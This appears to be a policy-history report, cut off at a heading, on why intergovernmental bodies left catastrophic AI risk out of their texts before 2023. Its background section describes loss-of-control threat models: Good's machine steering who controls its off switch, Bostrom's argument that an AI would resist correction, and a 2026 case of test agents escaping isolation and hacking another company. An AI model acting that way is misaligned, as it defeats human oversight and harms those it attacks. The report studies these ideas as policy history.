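# Why catastrophic AI risk stayed off intergovernmental agendas before 2023

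## Background: the warnings, the forums and the competing explanations

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A handful of scientists had warned of it since the 1950s, and national newspapers had reported the warning by 2015. From about 2016, governments often discussed AI in bodies including the United Nations and the G7. They adopted principles on matters such as fairness, privacy and transparency, but almost nothing on catastrophic risk until 2023.

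A subject is on the intergovernmental agenda when states formally discuss it, negotiate over it or adopt texts on it in an intergovernmental body. A subject may be absent because officials know it well but keep it off the agenda, or because they never think to add it, and the record looks the same in both cases. There are at least six competing explanations for the absence of catastrophic AI risk before 2023.

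### What the terms mean

If a person with no training in biology used an AI model to engineer a pathogen that killed millions, that would be the kind of catastrophe this report covers, even though the AI stayed under human control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices in this way.

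Loss of control, a different route to disaster, covers situations in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The statistician I. J. Good sketched one in 1970, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) reproduced it in a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Good pointed out that anyone who plans to switch off a dangerous machine depends on its operators. The machine could recommend who gets that job, favouring older men who would not mind losing it, and see that they earn well. It could later replace them with robots, so that nobody who wanted to switch it off could reach the switch.

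Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the failure must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases with no clear path back to control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces a broader definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An episode in mid-2026 arguably falls between the two, because control failed but not permanently. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI worked out what had happened only afterwards.

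Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A program that only plays chess is narrow, even if it beats every human. One that could also draft a contract, debug software and learn an unfamiliar game from its rulebook about as well as a capable person would be much closer to AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI with the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult" and proposes scoring AI systems from 0% to 100% with cognitive tests that people already take. AGI matters here because most of the early warnings assumed either AGI or superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds people in virtually every field, which made a political question depend on a forecast nobody could check.

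### Who had warned by 2015

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described how this might happen. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes his 1965 article, in which he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything again, provided the first such machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

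In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, "under the control of the United Nations", because several might come into conflict. In 1970 he called for an association to consider the matter, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. So the idea of handing advanced AI to an intergovernmental body is about as old as the modern form of the warning. But an official who read him in 1990 had some reason not to take the idea seriously. Good had guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes a line in which he makes human survival depend on building it early.

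The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) made the case at book length in *Superintelligence*. His argument relies on two claims, which Brundage (2015) sets out in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a system as clever as Einstein could have the final goal of counting blades of grass. The second is that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Together, these claims imply that a superintelligent system with a carelessly chosen goal would resist correction and compete with people for what they need. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe was likely unless designers took great care. He was less definite about dates, giving human-level AI a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century.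 He also thought the outcome could be extremely good as well as fatal.

Several prominent researchers disagreed with Bostrom. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread across many projects, so no single project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and how fast it later improves, which weakens the case for a sudden takeoff. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, suspected that complexity might stall AI progress. Bostrom's book convinced Brundage that the risk deserved immediate research, but he found little in it that a government could act on. Its main policy principle was to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, with few specifics on which technologies or how.

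In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek took the warning to newspaper readers in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article for *The Independent*. They wrote that the creation of AI might be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. They argued that its effects depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes did serious research on the problem.

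The article also shows why it would be hard to get governments to take up the subject. It was prompted by a Hollywood film and began by asking readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. It treated autonomous weapons, for which the UN and Human Rights Watch already wanted a treaty, as a near-term problem and loss of control as a later one. A diplomat could therefore agree with the whole article and still deal with the weapons first.

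### The forums and their powers

Eight forums account for most of the AI diplomacy of the period.

| Forum | Members through 2022 | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations General Assembly | 193 states | Recommendations on any subject within the UN Charter |
| UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture | 193 states | Recommendations by majority; treaties by two-thirds, which bind the states that ratify them |
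| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | 38 states, mostly rich | Binding decisions and non-binding recommendations |
| G7 | Seven large advanced economies, with the European Union | Joint statements by leaders and ministers, with no legal force |
| G20 | 19 large economies and the European Union | Joint statements, with no legal force |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states | Treaties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which bind the states that ratify them |
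| Geneva talks on conventional weapons | About 125 states that have joined a 1980 convention | New protocols by consensus, which bind the states that accept them |
| Global Partnership on AI | 15 founding members in 2020, 29 by the end of 2022 | Expert reports and projects, with no power to bind anyone |

Any UN member could have raised catastrophic AI risk in the General Assembly in any year. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, the Assembly may discuss and make recommendations on any question within the Charter, apart from disputes that the Security Council is handling. Passing a resolution is harder. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, and members usually negotiate informally until they can adopt a text without a vote, which lets a stubborn minority weaken it. Even an adopted resolution does not bind states, as E-International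 Relations' *Why Have Resolutions of the UN General Assembly* explains.

The OECD's legal instruments include decisions that bind every member except those that abstain, but for AI its members chose a non-binding recommendation. The distinction may matter less than it seems. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil´s environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023) notes that the OECD cannot impose sanctions for breach of either instrument, so both rely on peer pressure.

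Membership probably mattered as much as legal powers. China belonged to the UN, UNESCO and the G20 and took part in the Geneva talks, but it was not a member of the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe or the Global Partnership. The United States was outside UNESCO from the end of 2018 until July 2023. Of these forums, only the General Assembly, the G20 and the Geneva talks included both leading AI powers throughout.

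Most of what these bodies adopt is not legally binding. A sentence about loss of control in a G20 statement would have obliged no government to do anything. Fear of legal commitment therefore cannot explain much of the omission, although states do fight over wording because a phrase can later become an obligation.

The period ends in November 2023 with a summit in England, outside all eight forums. There, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and named "unintended issues of control" as one source of risk.

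### How to explain an absence

Most subjects never reach an intergovernmental agenda, and John Kingdon's multiple streams model, a standard theory of agenda-setting, treats attention, rather than its absence, as what needs explaining. The absence of catastrophic AI risk before 2023 still needs explaining because states discussed AI at length but left out the warnings about catastrophe.

A discussion that never happened leaves no minutes, so researchers need other evidence. Drafts are the best substitute. If an early draft has a passage on long-term risk and the final version lacks it, somebody took it out, and a researcher can ask the drafters why. The next best option is to compare forums with different members and staff, the years before and after some event, or AI and other improbable dangers that did win official attention, such as asteroid impacts. None of these methods cleanly isolates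 a cause. Several causes may each have been enough alone, in which case removing one would have changed nothing, and the causes may have differed between forums in Geneva and Paris.

Keyword searches are an unreliable way to tell whether a document addresses catastrophic AI risk. The Bletchley Declaration marks the topic's arrival on intergovernmental agendas, yet a search for "extinction", "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" would miss it because it contains none of those terms. Anyone who concludes that earlier documents did not address the risk has to have read them as generously as the Declaration.

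An explanation that fits every possible record is worthless, so each candidate needs a prediction that could fail.

The first explanation is that officials found the risk too speculative. Good's predicted date had passed, and respected researchers disputed Bostrom's argument. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench useless measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. If this explanation is right, governments should have paid more attention as the evidence grew. It fails if evidence accumulated for years without a response, or if governments acted in 2023 without having learned anything new about the danger itself.

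Who did the drafting may have mattered more. An issue frame is a way of describing a subject that settles what counts as the problem and who is competent to solve it. Once governments had described AI as a matter of ethics and rights, they gave the drafting to specialists in those fields, who may have seen a machine beyond human control as someone else's responsibility. If framing explains the omission, catastrophic risk should have been excluded where ethics specialists drafted and better received where engineers or security officials did. Silence on the subject in the Geneva talks, which are run by diplomats and military experts, would count against this explanation.

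The marginality explanation is that hardly anyone asked intergovernmental bodies to address catastrophic AI risk. The risk community, meaning the researchers, funders and advocates who worked on the subject before 2023, was small. The four institutes that Hawking and his co-authors listed made up much of it in 2014. According to this explanation, intergovernmental texts left out the risk because the community was absent when they were drafted. The explanation would be weaker if a well-placed advocate had argued for a passage on the risk and lost, or if such a passage had appeared without any advocate's involvement.

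The ridicule explanation differs in assuming that officials did worry. It holds that they avoided the subject, whatever its merits, because of the "giggle factor", the tendency of a subject to provoke laughter. If this is correct, officials were concerned in private but left the subject out of public texts. This is the hardest prediction to test, because the evidence consists largely of interviews and memories, and after 2023 officials have good reason to remember having been worried. Candid records from the time showing that officials were indifferent would refute the explanation.

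One possible explanation is capability surprise, meaning AI progress that comes sooner than experts or officials expected. If it is correct, intergovernmental attention to catastrophic AI risk should have stayed low for a long time and then jumped after a visible advance. A striking advance that did not increase that attention would count against the explanation. Defenders could reply that the advance was not visible enough, but unless they had defined visibility beforehand, no evidence could refute their claim.

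The state rivalry explanation predicts that attention to catastrophic risk should fall when competition rises, even as AI improves, because governments that see AI as a contest have reason to avoid talk of dangers that might slow them down. This is the most unusual prediction of the six explanations, which helps distinguish rivalry from the others. Speculativeness and capability surprise, for example, both predict more attention as the technology advances. The Bletchley declaration seems at first to count against the rivalry explanation, since the United States and China both joined it while competing openly over AI.

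## What intergovernmental documents said about catastrophic AI risk through 2022

The G7, the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO all adopted texts on AI between 2018 and 2021. Each includes something on safety and human control, but the G7, OECD and G20 texts contain nothing about human extinction or AI systems that people could no longer stop. UNESCO's text comes closer with a sentence about the long term, although that sentence concerns human dignity rather than survival.

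The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which names both catastrophic harm and problems of control, offers a fair standard for these earlier texts. A text that names either one makes a clear mention. A weak mention is a general passage on safety, human control or the distant future that governments could carry out in full without considering a catastrophe. For example, a bank that lets its staff overrule a credit-scoring program has human oversight, but that oversight would not help against a system able to prevent people from switching it off. A text with neither kind of mention counts as silent.

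### What the G7, the OECD and the G20 meant by safety

The G7's 2018 *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* set out twelve commitments, three of which use the word "safety". In one that is mostly about privacy, G7 leaders promised to promote industry research on "safety, assurance, data quality, and data security". They also listed safety among issues such as liability and gender bias. They came closest to addressing loss of control when they promised to "provide guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making processes".

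Nothing suggests that the leaders had work on controlling superintelligent systems in mind, although a generous reader could count it as industry research on safety. They could have kept all twelve commitments without anyone doing such work. Six of the commitments mention women or gender, so lack of space does not explain the omission.

The OECD went into more detail in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society had met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out its principles, and a committee of officials then turned the results into a draft. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD's 36 members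 at the time signed up, along with six non-members: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

Two passages in the OECD principles are relevant to catastrophic risk. One says that those who build or run AI should provide safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", to the extent that the context calls for them. The other says that AI systems should work properly even under misuse or adverse conditions, so that they "do not pose unreasonable safety risk".

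The OECD's own commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, suggests that the passage on safety was meant to cover ordinary product safety, although taken literally it also covers human extinction, which is plainly an unreasonable risk. The commentary refers governments to existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, for what makes a safety risk unreasonable. Its examples of products that poor digital security could make unsafe are cars and home appliances. Consumer law relies on testing products, recalling them and compensating buyers, so it offers little protection against a system that nobody has built yet and that nobody could recall.

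The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence also assumed that people would stay in charge. It defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", and said that the decision to retire a system could come at any point while it was in operation. Bostrom's argument was about systems whose objectives people might not control and which they might be unable to shut down.

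Later revisions show the gap in the 2019 text more clearly. In November 2023 the OECD changed its definition of an AI system to cover "explicit or implicit objectives". In May 2024 it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD says it made the 2024 change to address safety concerns, which suggests that its members did not think the old clause dealt with them.

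In June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its principles, trade and digital economy ministers of the G20 (2019) also adopted them at a meeting in Tsukuba, Japan. This brought in China, which had no vote at the OECD. The ministers described the principles as non-binding. In an annex, the G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the OECD's accompanying recommendations to governments, which is weaker wording.

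The G20 ministers also listed the challenges they saw in AI: changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and the need to build up AI skills. The OECD's members had written a similar list that also included competition, inequality, democracy and human rights. Both lists are open-ended, and the drafters could have added another item in a few words. The G20 ministers also wrote that AI may present these challenges "like other emerging technologies". They were describing a far more ordinary technology than the one Hawking and his co-authors had warned about, and their list is reasonable for such a technology.

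### UNESCO's sentence about the long term

On 23 November 2021 UNESCO's General Conference adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which AlgorithmWatch welcomed as the first truly global framework on the subject (*UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, 2021). Comparing the adopted text with a public early draft shows how the passage on the long term changed.

An expert group wrote UNESCO's *First version of a draft text of a recommendation* (2020) online that spring, during the pandemic. The experts noted that AI systems could do things that previously only living beings, and in some cases only humans, could do. In the long term, they wrote, AI could even challenge people's "special sense of experience and consciousness". They thought this would raise concerns about human autonomy, worth and dignity, "but this is not yet the case".

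UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) kept the sentence after eighteen months of consultation and negotiation, but without the reassurance at the end. The final version describes a challenge to "humans' special sense of experience and agency" and has a longer list of concerns, including human self-understanding and social interaction. It also omits "consciousness", perhaps the most speculative word in the original. Comparing the two versions doesn't show why the reassurance was removed. The negotiators may have thought it was out of date, or they may only have been tidying a long sentence.

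UNESCO's 193 member states accepted a prediction about the distant effects of AI in a formal text. This is evidence that diplomats would not strike out everything speculative, although a European Union expert group had cut long-term risk from its guidelines in 2019. The UNESCO prediction was about how people would see themselves alongside very capable machines, and states could share that concern while expecting the machines to follow instructions exactly.

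UNESCO's members were firmer than the OECD's about human control. They agreed that people should make the final decision when its effects may be "irreversible or difficult to reverse" or when lives are at stake, and that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". Both passages would apply to a hospital that uses software to decide which patients to treat first, and the second echoes the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

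UNESCO's members used "ceded" for decisions that people choose to hand to a machine, and they wrote that the choice to cede control in limited contexts "remains that of humans". A rule about who may delegate a decision does not address the loss of control in Good's story of the off switch, where nobody makes that choice.

A generous reader could find catastrophic risk covered in other passages of UNESCO's recommendation. Its section on dignity says AI should leave no human being or community "harmed or subordinated", which would rule out an AI takeover, among many other things. One of its objectives is to safeguard the interests of "present and future generations". A government could treat that as a reason to prevent extinction or to limit AI's carbon footprint, which the recommendation does mention. A keyword search for "existential" would also find a match, but the word describes the natural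 environment, which the recommendation calls an "existential necessity" for humanity.

### Two new bodies with other work to do

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 to bring experts together on AI policy. Its findings bound nobody, so it could have examined an uncertain risk with little political difficulty. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave it four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The statement never uses the words "safety" or "risk", which makes it the only main text that clearly leaves out the subject.

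The founders also asked the partnership's experts to investigate how AI could help countries respond to COVID-19. Evidently the founders could add a subject at short notice once they agreed it was urgent. The experts in the responsible AI group might have taken up long-term risk on their own initiative, but nothing in the statement directed them to do so.

The Council of Europe had more power, because it could prepare a binding treaty. In September 2019 its Committee of Ministers asked a new committee to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The framework was to follow the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*. The committee adopted its study in December 2020 at an online meeting of more than 200 members, participants and observers,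 according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*.

The main conclusion of the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) was that existing rules did not provide enough legal certainty or trust. Inside Privacy's *The Council of Europe publishes feasibility study* reports that the committee proposed a mixture of binding and non-binding instruments. Europe's leading human rights organisation was therefore ready to consider new law on AI in 2020, before ChatGPT and without a disaster to prompt it. However, the ministers had asked only about rights, democracy and the rule of law. Catastrophic risk was not part of the stated task, though it could have been included under the right to life.

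### The 2015 briefing at the United Nations

Delegates at the United Nations had heard the full warning about catastrophic AI risk before governments wrote any of these texts. In October 2015, Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at a General Assembly side event at UN headquarters in New York. Georgia's mission to the UN organised the event with the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). UNICRI reported 130 participants from more than 65 countries, about a third of the UN's membership, in its account of the event, *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015).

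Many of the attendees had probably come for another subject, since the event was mainly about national plans for dealing with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Georgia had been the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's support, and it wanted to help others do the same. *AI safety at the United Nations* (Tegmark, 2015) listed when the two talks start in the video, for anyone who wanted to skip ahead. Tegmark's begins after almost two hours, and Bostrom's follows twenty minutes later.

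According to Gizmodo, Bostrom told delegates that superintelligence was an existential risk, which he defined as a risk of the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He worried less about earthquakes, plagues and asteroids than about technologies people would invent in the coming century, because humanity had already survived the natural dangers. He said the most critical problem was how to keep a superintelligent system under control, known as the control problem. He said the obvious solutions fail on closer examination, and that developers would need a working one before they built the system.

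Bostrom then asked for a field of research on the control problem that would attract leading mathematicians and computer scientists. He also wanted the people working on AI safety to collaborate closely with the people developing AI, and everyone involved in long-range AI projects to adopt a "common good principle", under which they would develop superintelligence for all of humanity and not for particular individuals or companies.

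These were sensible requests for 2015, but scientists, funders and companies would have had to carry them out. Gizmodo reports no call for a treaty, a resolution or a UN body. Even a delegate whom Bostrom had convinced would have had nothing to propose, except perhaps a research grant.

UNICRI's account of the same event does not mention superintelligence or extinction, so an official who relied on it would not have learned that Bostrom had warned about machines that nobody could control. UNICRI wrote that AI could have far-reaching effects on security, then turned to misuse by terrorists, who might use autonomous systems to deliver chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Cindy Smith, the institute's director, spoke of a shared responsibility to prevent "the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs".

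Sources give different dates for the UN meeting. UNICRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, give 7 October. Gizmodo gives 14 October, which cannot be right because the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) appeared on 12 October and placed the meeting in the previous week. Gizmodo may have used the date Tegmark posted the video, which was 14 October.

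UNICRI had just started a programme on the security implications of AI and robotics, and more events followed the briefing. UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) describes the next one, held in The Hague on 30 November, where UNICRI and its partners gave a briefing on robots and autonomous systems to states that had joined the chemical weapons treaty. A session in New York followed a week later for a group of countries with an interest in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and a training course for journalists followed in March 2016.

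*Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze, 2016) is a set of slides on the programme's work, prepared for a talk in The Hague by Irakli Beridze, then UNICRI's senior strategy and policy adviser. One slide, headed "An Existential Risk?", comes straight after slides about a drone carrying radioactive material that landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office and about drones over French nuclear sites. Most of the other slides cover what AI could do for the UN's development goals and how UNICRI might help policymakers understand both risks and benefits. So at least one UN official was still raising the question of existential risk a year after Bostrom's talk, while the G7 and the OECD were not.

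UNICRI opened a permanent centre for AI and robotics in The Hague in September 2017, headed by Beridze and supported by the city and the Dutch foreign ministry. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes the centre as working on crime prevention, criminal justice and the rule of law. Its priorities include terrorist use of AI, deepfakes, facial recognition and online child sexual abuse. In November 2021 UNICRI and INTERPOL, the international police organisation, began a new phase of work on a guide to responsible AI for police forces, with European Commission funding (UNICRI 2021).

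All of this work is useful and typical of a crime research institute, but the one part of the UN that had heard arguments about the control problem built its AI work around other subjects. The evidence does not show that anybody at UNICRI rejected Bostrom's argument. Beridze's colleagues had a mandate, partners and funders for work on crime, and Bostrom had asked mostly for research that a UN crime institute could not do.

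### Existential risk elsewhere in the UN's documents

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library, a large collection of the organisation's documents, for mentions of existential risks. They counted 97, of which 67 (69%) were about nuclear war. That left 30 for everything else, including AI, supervolcanoes, engineered organisms and existential risk as a general category.

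Boyd and Wilson offered the count as an illustration in an opinion article, not as a full survey. It may have missed passages that expressed the idea in different words, but the number is so small that AI would still be a marginal subject even if the error were large.

The share that went to nuclear war suggests that UN officials and diplomats were willing to discuss the end of humanity in writing, at least when the weapons already existed. Boyd and Wilson wanted member states to treat AI and several other threats the same way as nuclear war and asteroids, on which the UN had already acted. Unlike Bostrom in 2015, they addressed this request to governments.

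The most senior exception came a year later, on 10 September 2021, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres released a report called *Our Common Agenda*. In *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, finm and ab (2021) summarized it for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and that much of the risk community came from. They found that the report explicitly discussed "existential risk" and "long-termism" and proposed institutions to represent future generations and manage catastrophic risks. They thought it signalled "unexpectedly strong interest from the UN".

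Their surprise is evidence of how little the risk community had come to expect. *Our Common Agenda* also shows that a UN document could use the term "existential risk" by the autumn of 2021, ten weeks before UNESCO's members adopted their sentence about dignity. But it was the Secretary-General's own report. It set out what he wanted states to do, and it committed no government to the view that AI might cause a catastrophe.

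Progress on its proposals was slow. One was for a regular UN report on global risks, but the United Nations (2025) did not publish the first until almost four years later. By then officials accepted that AI belonged in such a report, as IISD's headline, *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, shows.

### The texts compared

The table includes the 2015 briefing and the Secretary-General's report for comparison, although states adopted neither.

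| Text or event | Year | Closest passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN side event run by Georgia and UNICRI | 2015 | Bostrom's warning about extinction and the control problem | Clear mention, but no adopted text |
| G7 Charlevoix vision | 2018 | "guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making processes" | Weak mention |
| OECD recommendation | 2019 | AI should not pose "unreasonable safety risk" | Weak mention |
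| G20 ministers' statement | 2019 | The OECD's principles, including "robustness, security and safety" | Weak mention |
| Global Partnership on AI, founding statement | 2020 | A working group on "Responsible AI" | Silent |
| Council of Europe feasibility study | 2020 | A proposal for new law on AI and human rights | Preparatory study; catastrophe not part of the stated task |
| *Our Common Agenda* | 2021 | Discussion of "existential risk" in general | Clear mention of existential risk, but by the Secretary-General, not states |
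| UNESCO recommendation | 2021 | AI could challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency" | Weak mention: long-term, but about dignity |

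## Kingdon's multiple streams model applied to AI before 2023

Delegates at the United Nations heard the full warning about catastrophic AI risk in 2015, but states then adopted a series of texts on AI without taking it up. The political scientist John Kingdon thought it was wrong to expect governments to deal with problems in order of importance, so in his view this would not necessarily be a lapse. His 1984 book on how subjects reach the US government's agenda drew on documents and 240 interviews about health and transport policy (Cairney and Jones, 2016, *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*). The model he built from them can also be used to identify what a subject lacked when it stayed off the agenda.

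### How the model works

Kingdon argued that noticing a problem, working out the options and choosing one are separate activities in government that can happen in any order, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*. He pictured them as three streams that only occasionally meet.

The problem stream consists of conditions that people may or may not come to see as the government's business. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, list three things that can draw attention to a condition: a worsening indicator, such as the unemployment rate; a focusing event, which is sudden and visible, such as a serious accident; and feedback showing that an existing programme is failing. Officials can interpret any of these in several ways, so somebody still has to persuade them that there is a problem. Kingdon thought that even a major event may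 not hold attention for long unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

In the policy stream, academics, civil servants, interest group analysts and other specialists develop proposals. They try them out on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and rework or drop the ones that meet resistance. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is technically feasible and affordable, fits the specialists' values and could win political support. Developing a proposal usually takes years, whereas attention to a problem can disappear in weeks, so specialists need to have a proposal ready before anyone wants it. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may not give a problem lasting attention until they know a solution exists.

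The politics stream covers who governs, what interest groups want and the national mood, which is officials' impression of public opinion.

A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three streams. A problem, such as a crisis, or a political change, such as a new government, can open a window, but even a brilliant proposal cannot. Policy entrepreneurs are the individuals or groups who work to connect a problem, a policy and a political opportunity. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave.

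Suppose marine engineers have spent ten years refining a rule that oil tankers must have double hulls. No government acts on it until a tanker breaks up off a popular beach and a minister, who must announce a response within days, learns that the rule is already written. If the engineers had started work on the day of the spill, newspapers would have stopped covering it long before they finished.

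### What changes between states

Researchers have applied the model to at least 65 countries, but seldom to relations between governments. Cairney and Jones examined 41 of the better applications, of which seven were about the European Union and one was about the UN.

The politics stream changes most when Kingdon's model is applied to intergovernmental bodies. The G20 has no government for voters to replace, and an election in one member state opens a policy window only in that state. Under consensus rules, the other members still have to agree, or at least not object, so a policy entrepreneur who wins over a dozen governments may fail because one objects.

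Some of those governments are autocracies, where campaigners can rarely use a free press to put pressure on leaders. Herweg and colleagues expect that the people who successfully raise problems there will be officials or members of the leader's circle, and that officials will be more willing to report a problem their own government did not cause. Catastrophic AI risk would have counted as such a problem in Beijing, but somebody close to the leadership would have had to raise it, since newspaper articles like Hawking's could do little there.

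It is also less clear who is responsible for a subject. Cairney and Jones describe studies of the European Union in which people were unsure which department was responsible for a policy. AI had at least eight possible forums. An advocate could in principle look for the one with the most receptive officials, but officials in each could just as easily assume that another forum would handle the difficult parts.

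The most useful precedent comes from the UN. In *How Climate-Induced Migration Entered the UN Policy Agenda in 2007–2010*, Jakobsson (2021) used the model to study people displaced by climate change. The subject had been a "technical non-issue" since the 1980s, then rose quickly up the agenda in 2007 as interest in climate and security grew. The Cancún Adaptation Framework formally recognized it in 2010, according to Jakobsson's abstract. Staff at the International Organization for Migration also lobbied for it, although most of their member states were reluctant at first. So the staff of an international body can act as entrepreneurs, and a subject may wait two decades even when UN climate talks are already under way. The seven years between Bostrom's briefing and the end of 2022 are not especially long by comparison.

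### Problems: nothing to point to

Catastrophic AI risk had no official indicator comparable to carbon dioxide levels for climate change. No government kept a statistic that would rise as loss of control became more likely. Several global AI indices existed, but Schiff (2023) observes in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* that they mostly measured things like data infrastructure, research output and skilled workers. A rising score on such an index meant that a country was doing well. Someone who accepted Bostrom's arguments might have found the rise alarming, but officials had no particular reason to.

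Feedback was out of the question, because it comes from programmes that disappoint, and no intergovernmental programme on the risk existed.

There were many AI incidents before 2023, but they drew attention to problems other than catastrophic risk. Self-driving cars crashed, police made wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and hiring software discriminated against women. In each case, a narrow system did its job badly and its owners could switch it off afterwards. Asteroid researchers could cite the comet that struck Jupiter in 1994 as evidence of the danger, but the release of ChatGPT, which eventually caught governments' attention, came only in the last weeks of 2022.

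Schiff measured which events and problems US officials wrote about, using 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed on its AI website as key to its strategy. They included strategies, executive orders, technical reports and international agreements, among them the OECD and G20 texts of 2019. From about 2,300 pages, he coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for problems, solutions, events and indicators. He sorted the events and indicators into "traditional" ones, broadly economic, technical or geopolitical, and "transformative" ones, such as protests, scandals and evidence of unfairness.

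Nearly 96% of the 274 focusing events and 84% of the 294 indicators were traditional. Schiff also looked for the expert warnings that were prominent in the media, such as those of Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and found them "hardly present".

The percentages are less informative about catastrophic risk than they seem, because Schiff counted expert concerns as traditional. If officials had quoted Hawking more often, the 96% would have been higher. Schiff's remark that such warnings were hardly present is more relevant. His notes offer some support for it, because he dropped artificial general intelligence (AGI) from his analysis of policy problems after finding fewer than 63 mentions of it, compared with a total of 4,689 for the sixteen problems he kept. Some US officials probably did write about AGI, though.

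US intelligence officials also noticed the kind of progress that worried Bostrom. In 2019 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cited AI's ability to surpass humans at chess and Go as an example of dramatic advances. The streams model suggests that someone needed to present the same fact as a warning, as an advocate might have done.

Schiff also recorded which issue frames officials used.

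| Issue frame | Documents that used it, out of 63 | Documents in which it was the most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Officials mentioned ethics almost as widely as innovation but spent much less time on it. They often defended it as a means to innovation, arguing, for example, that people would adopt AI sooner if they trusted it. They rarely discussed safety in terms of its effects on people. The problem they raised most often was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits.

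Schiff coded the documents alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have sorted the paragraphs the same way. He studied only US documents, mainly from the executive branch, which leaves out congressional hearings, private conversations and the views of diplomats from other countries. But a subject that officials of a leading AI power hardly wrote about lacked an important sponsor in international forums.

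### Policies: few proposals a diplomat could table

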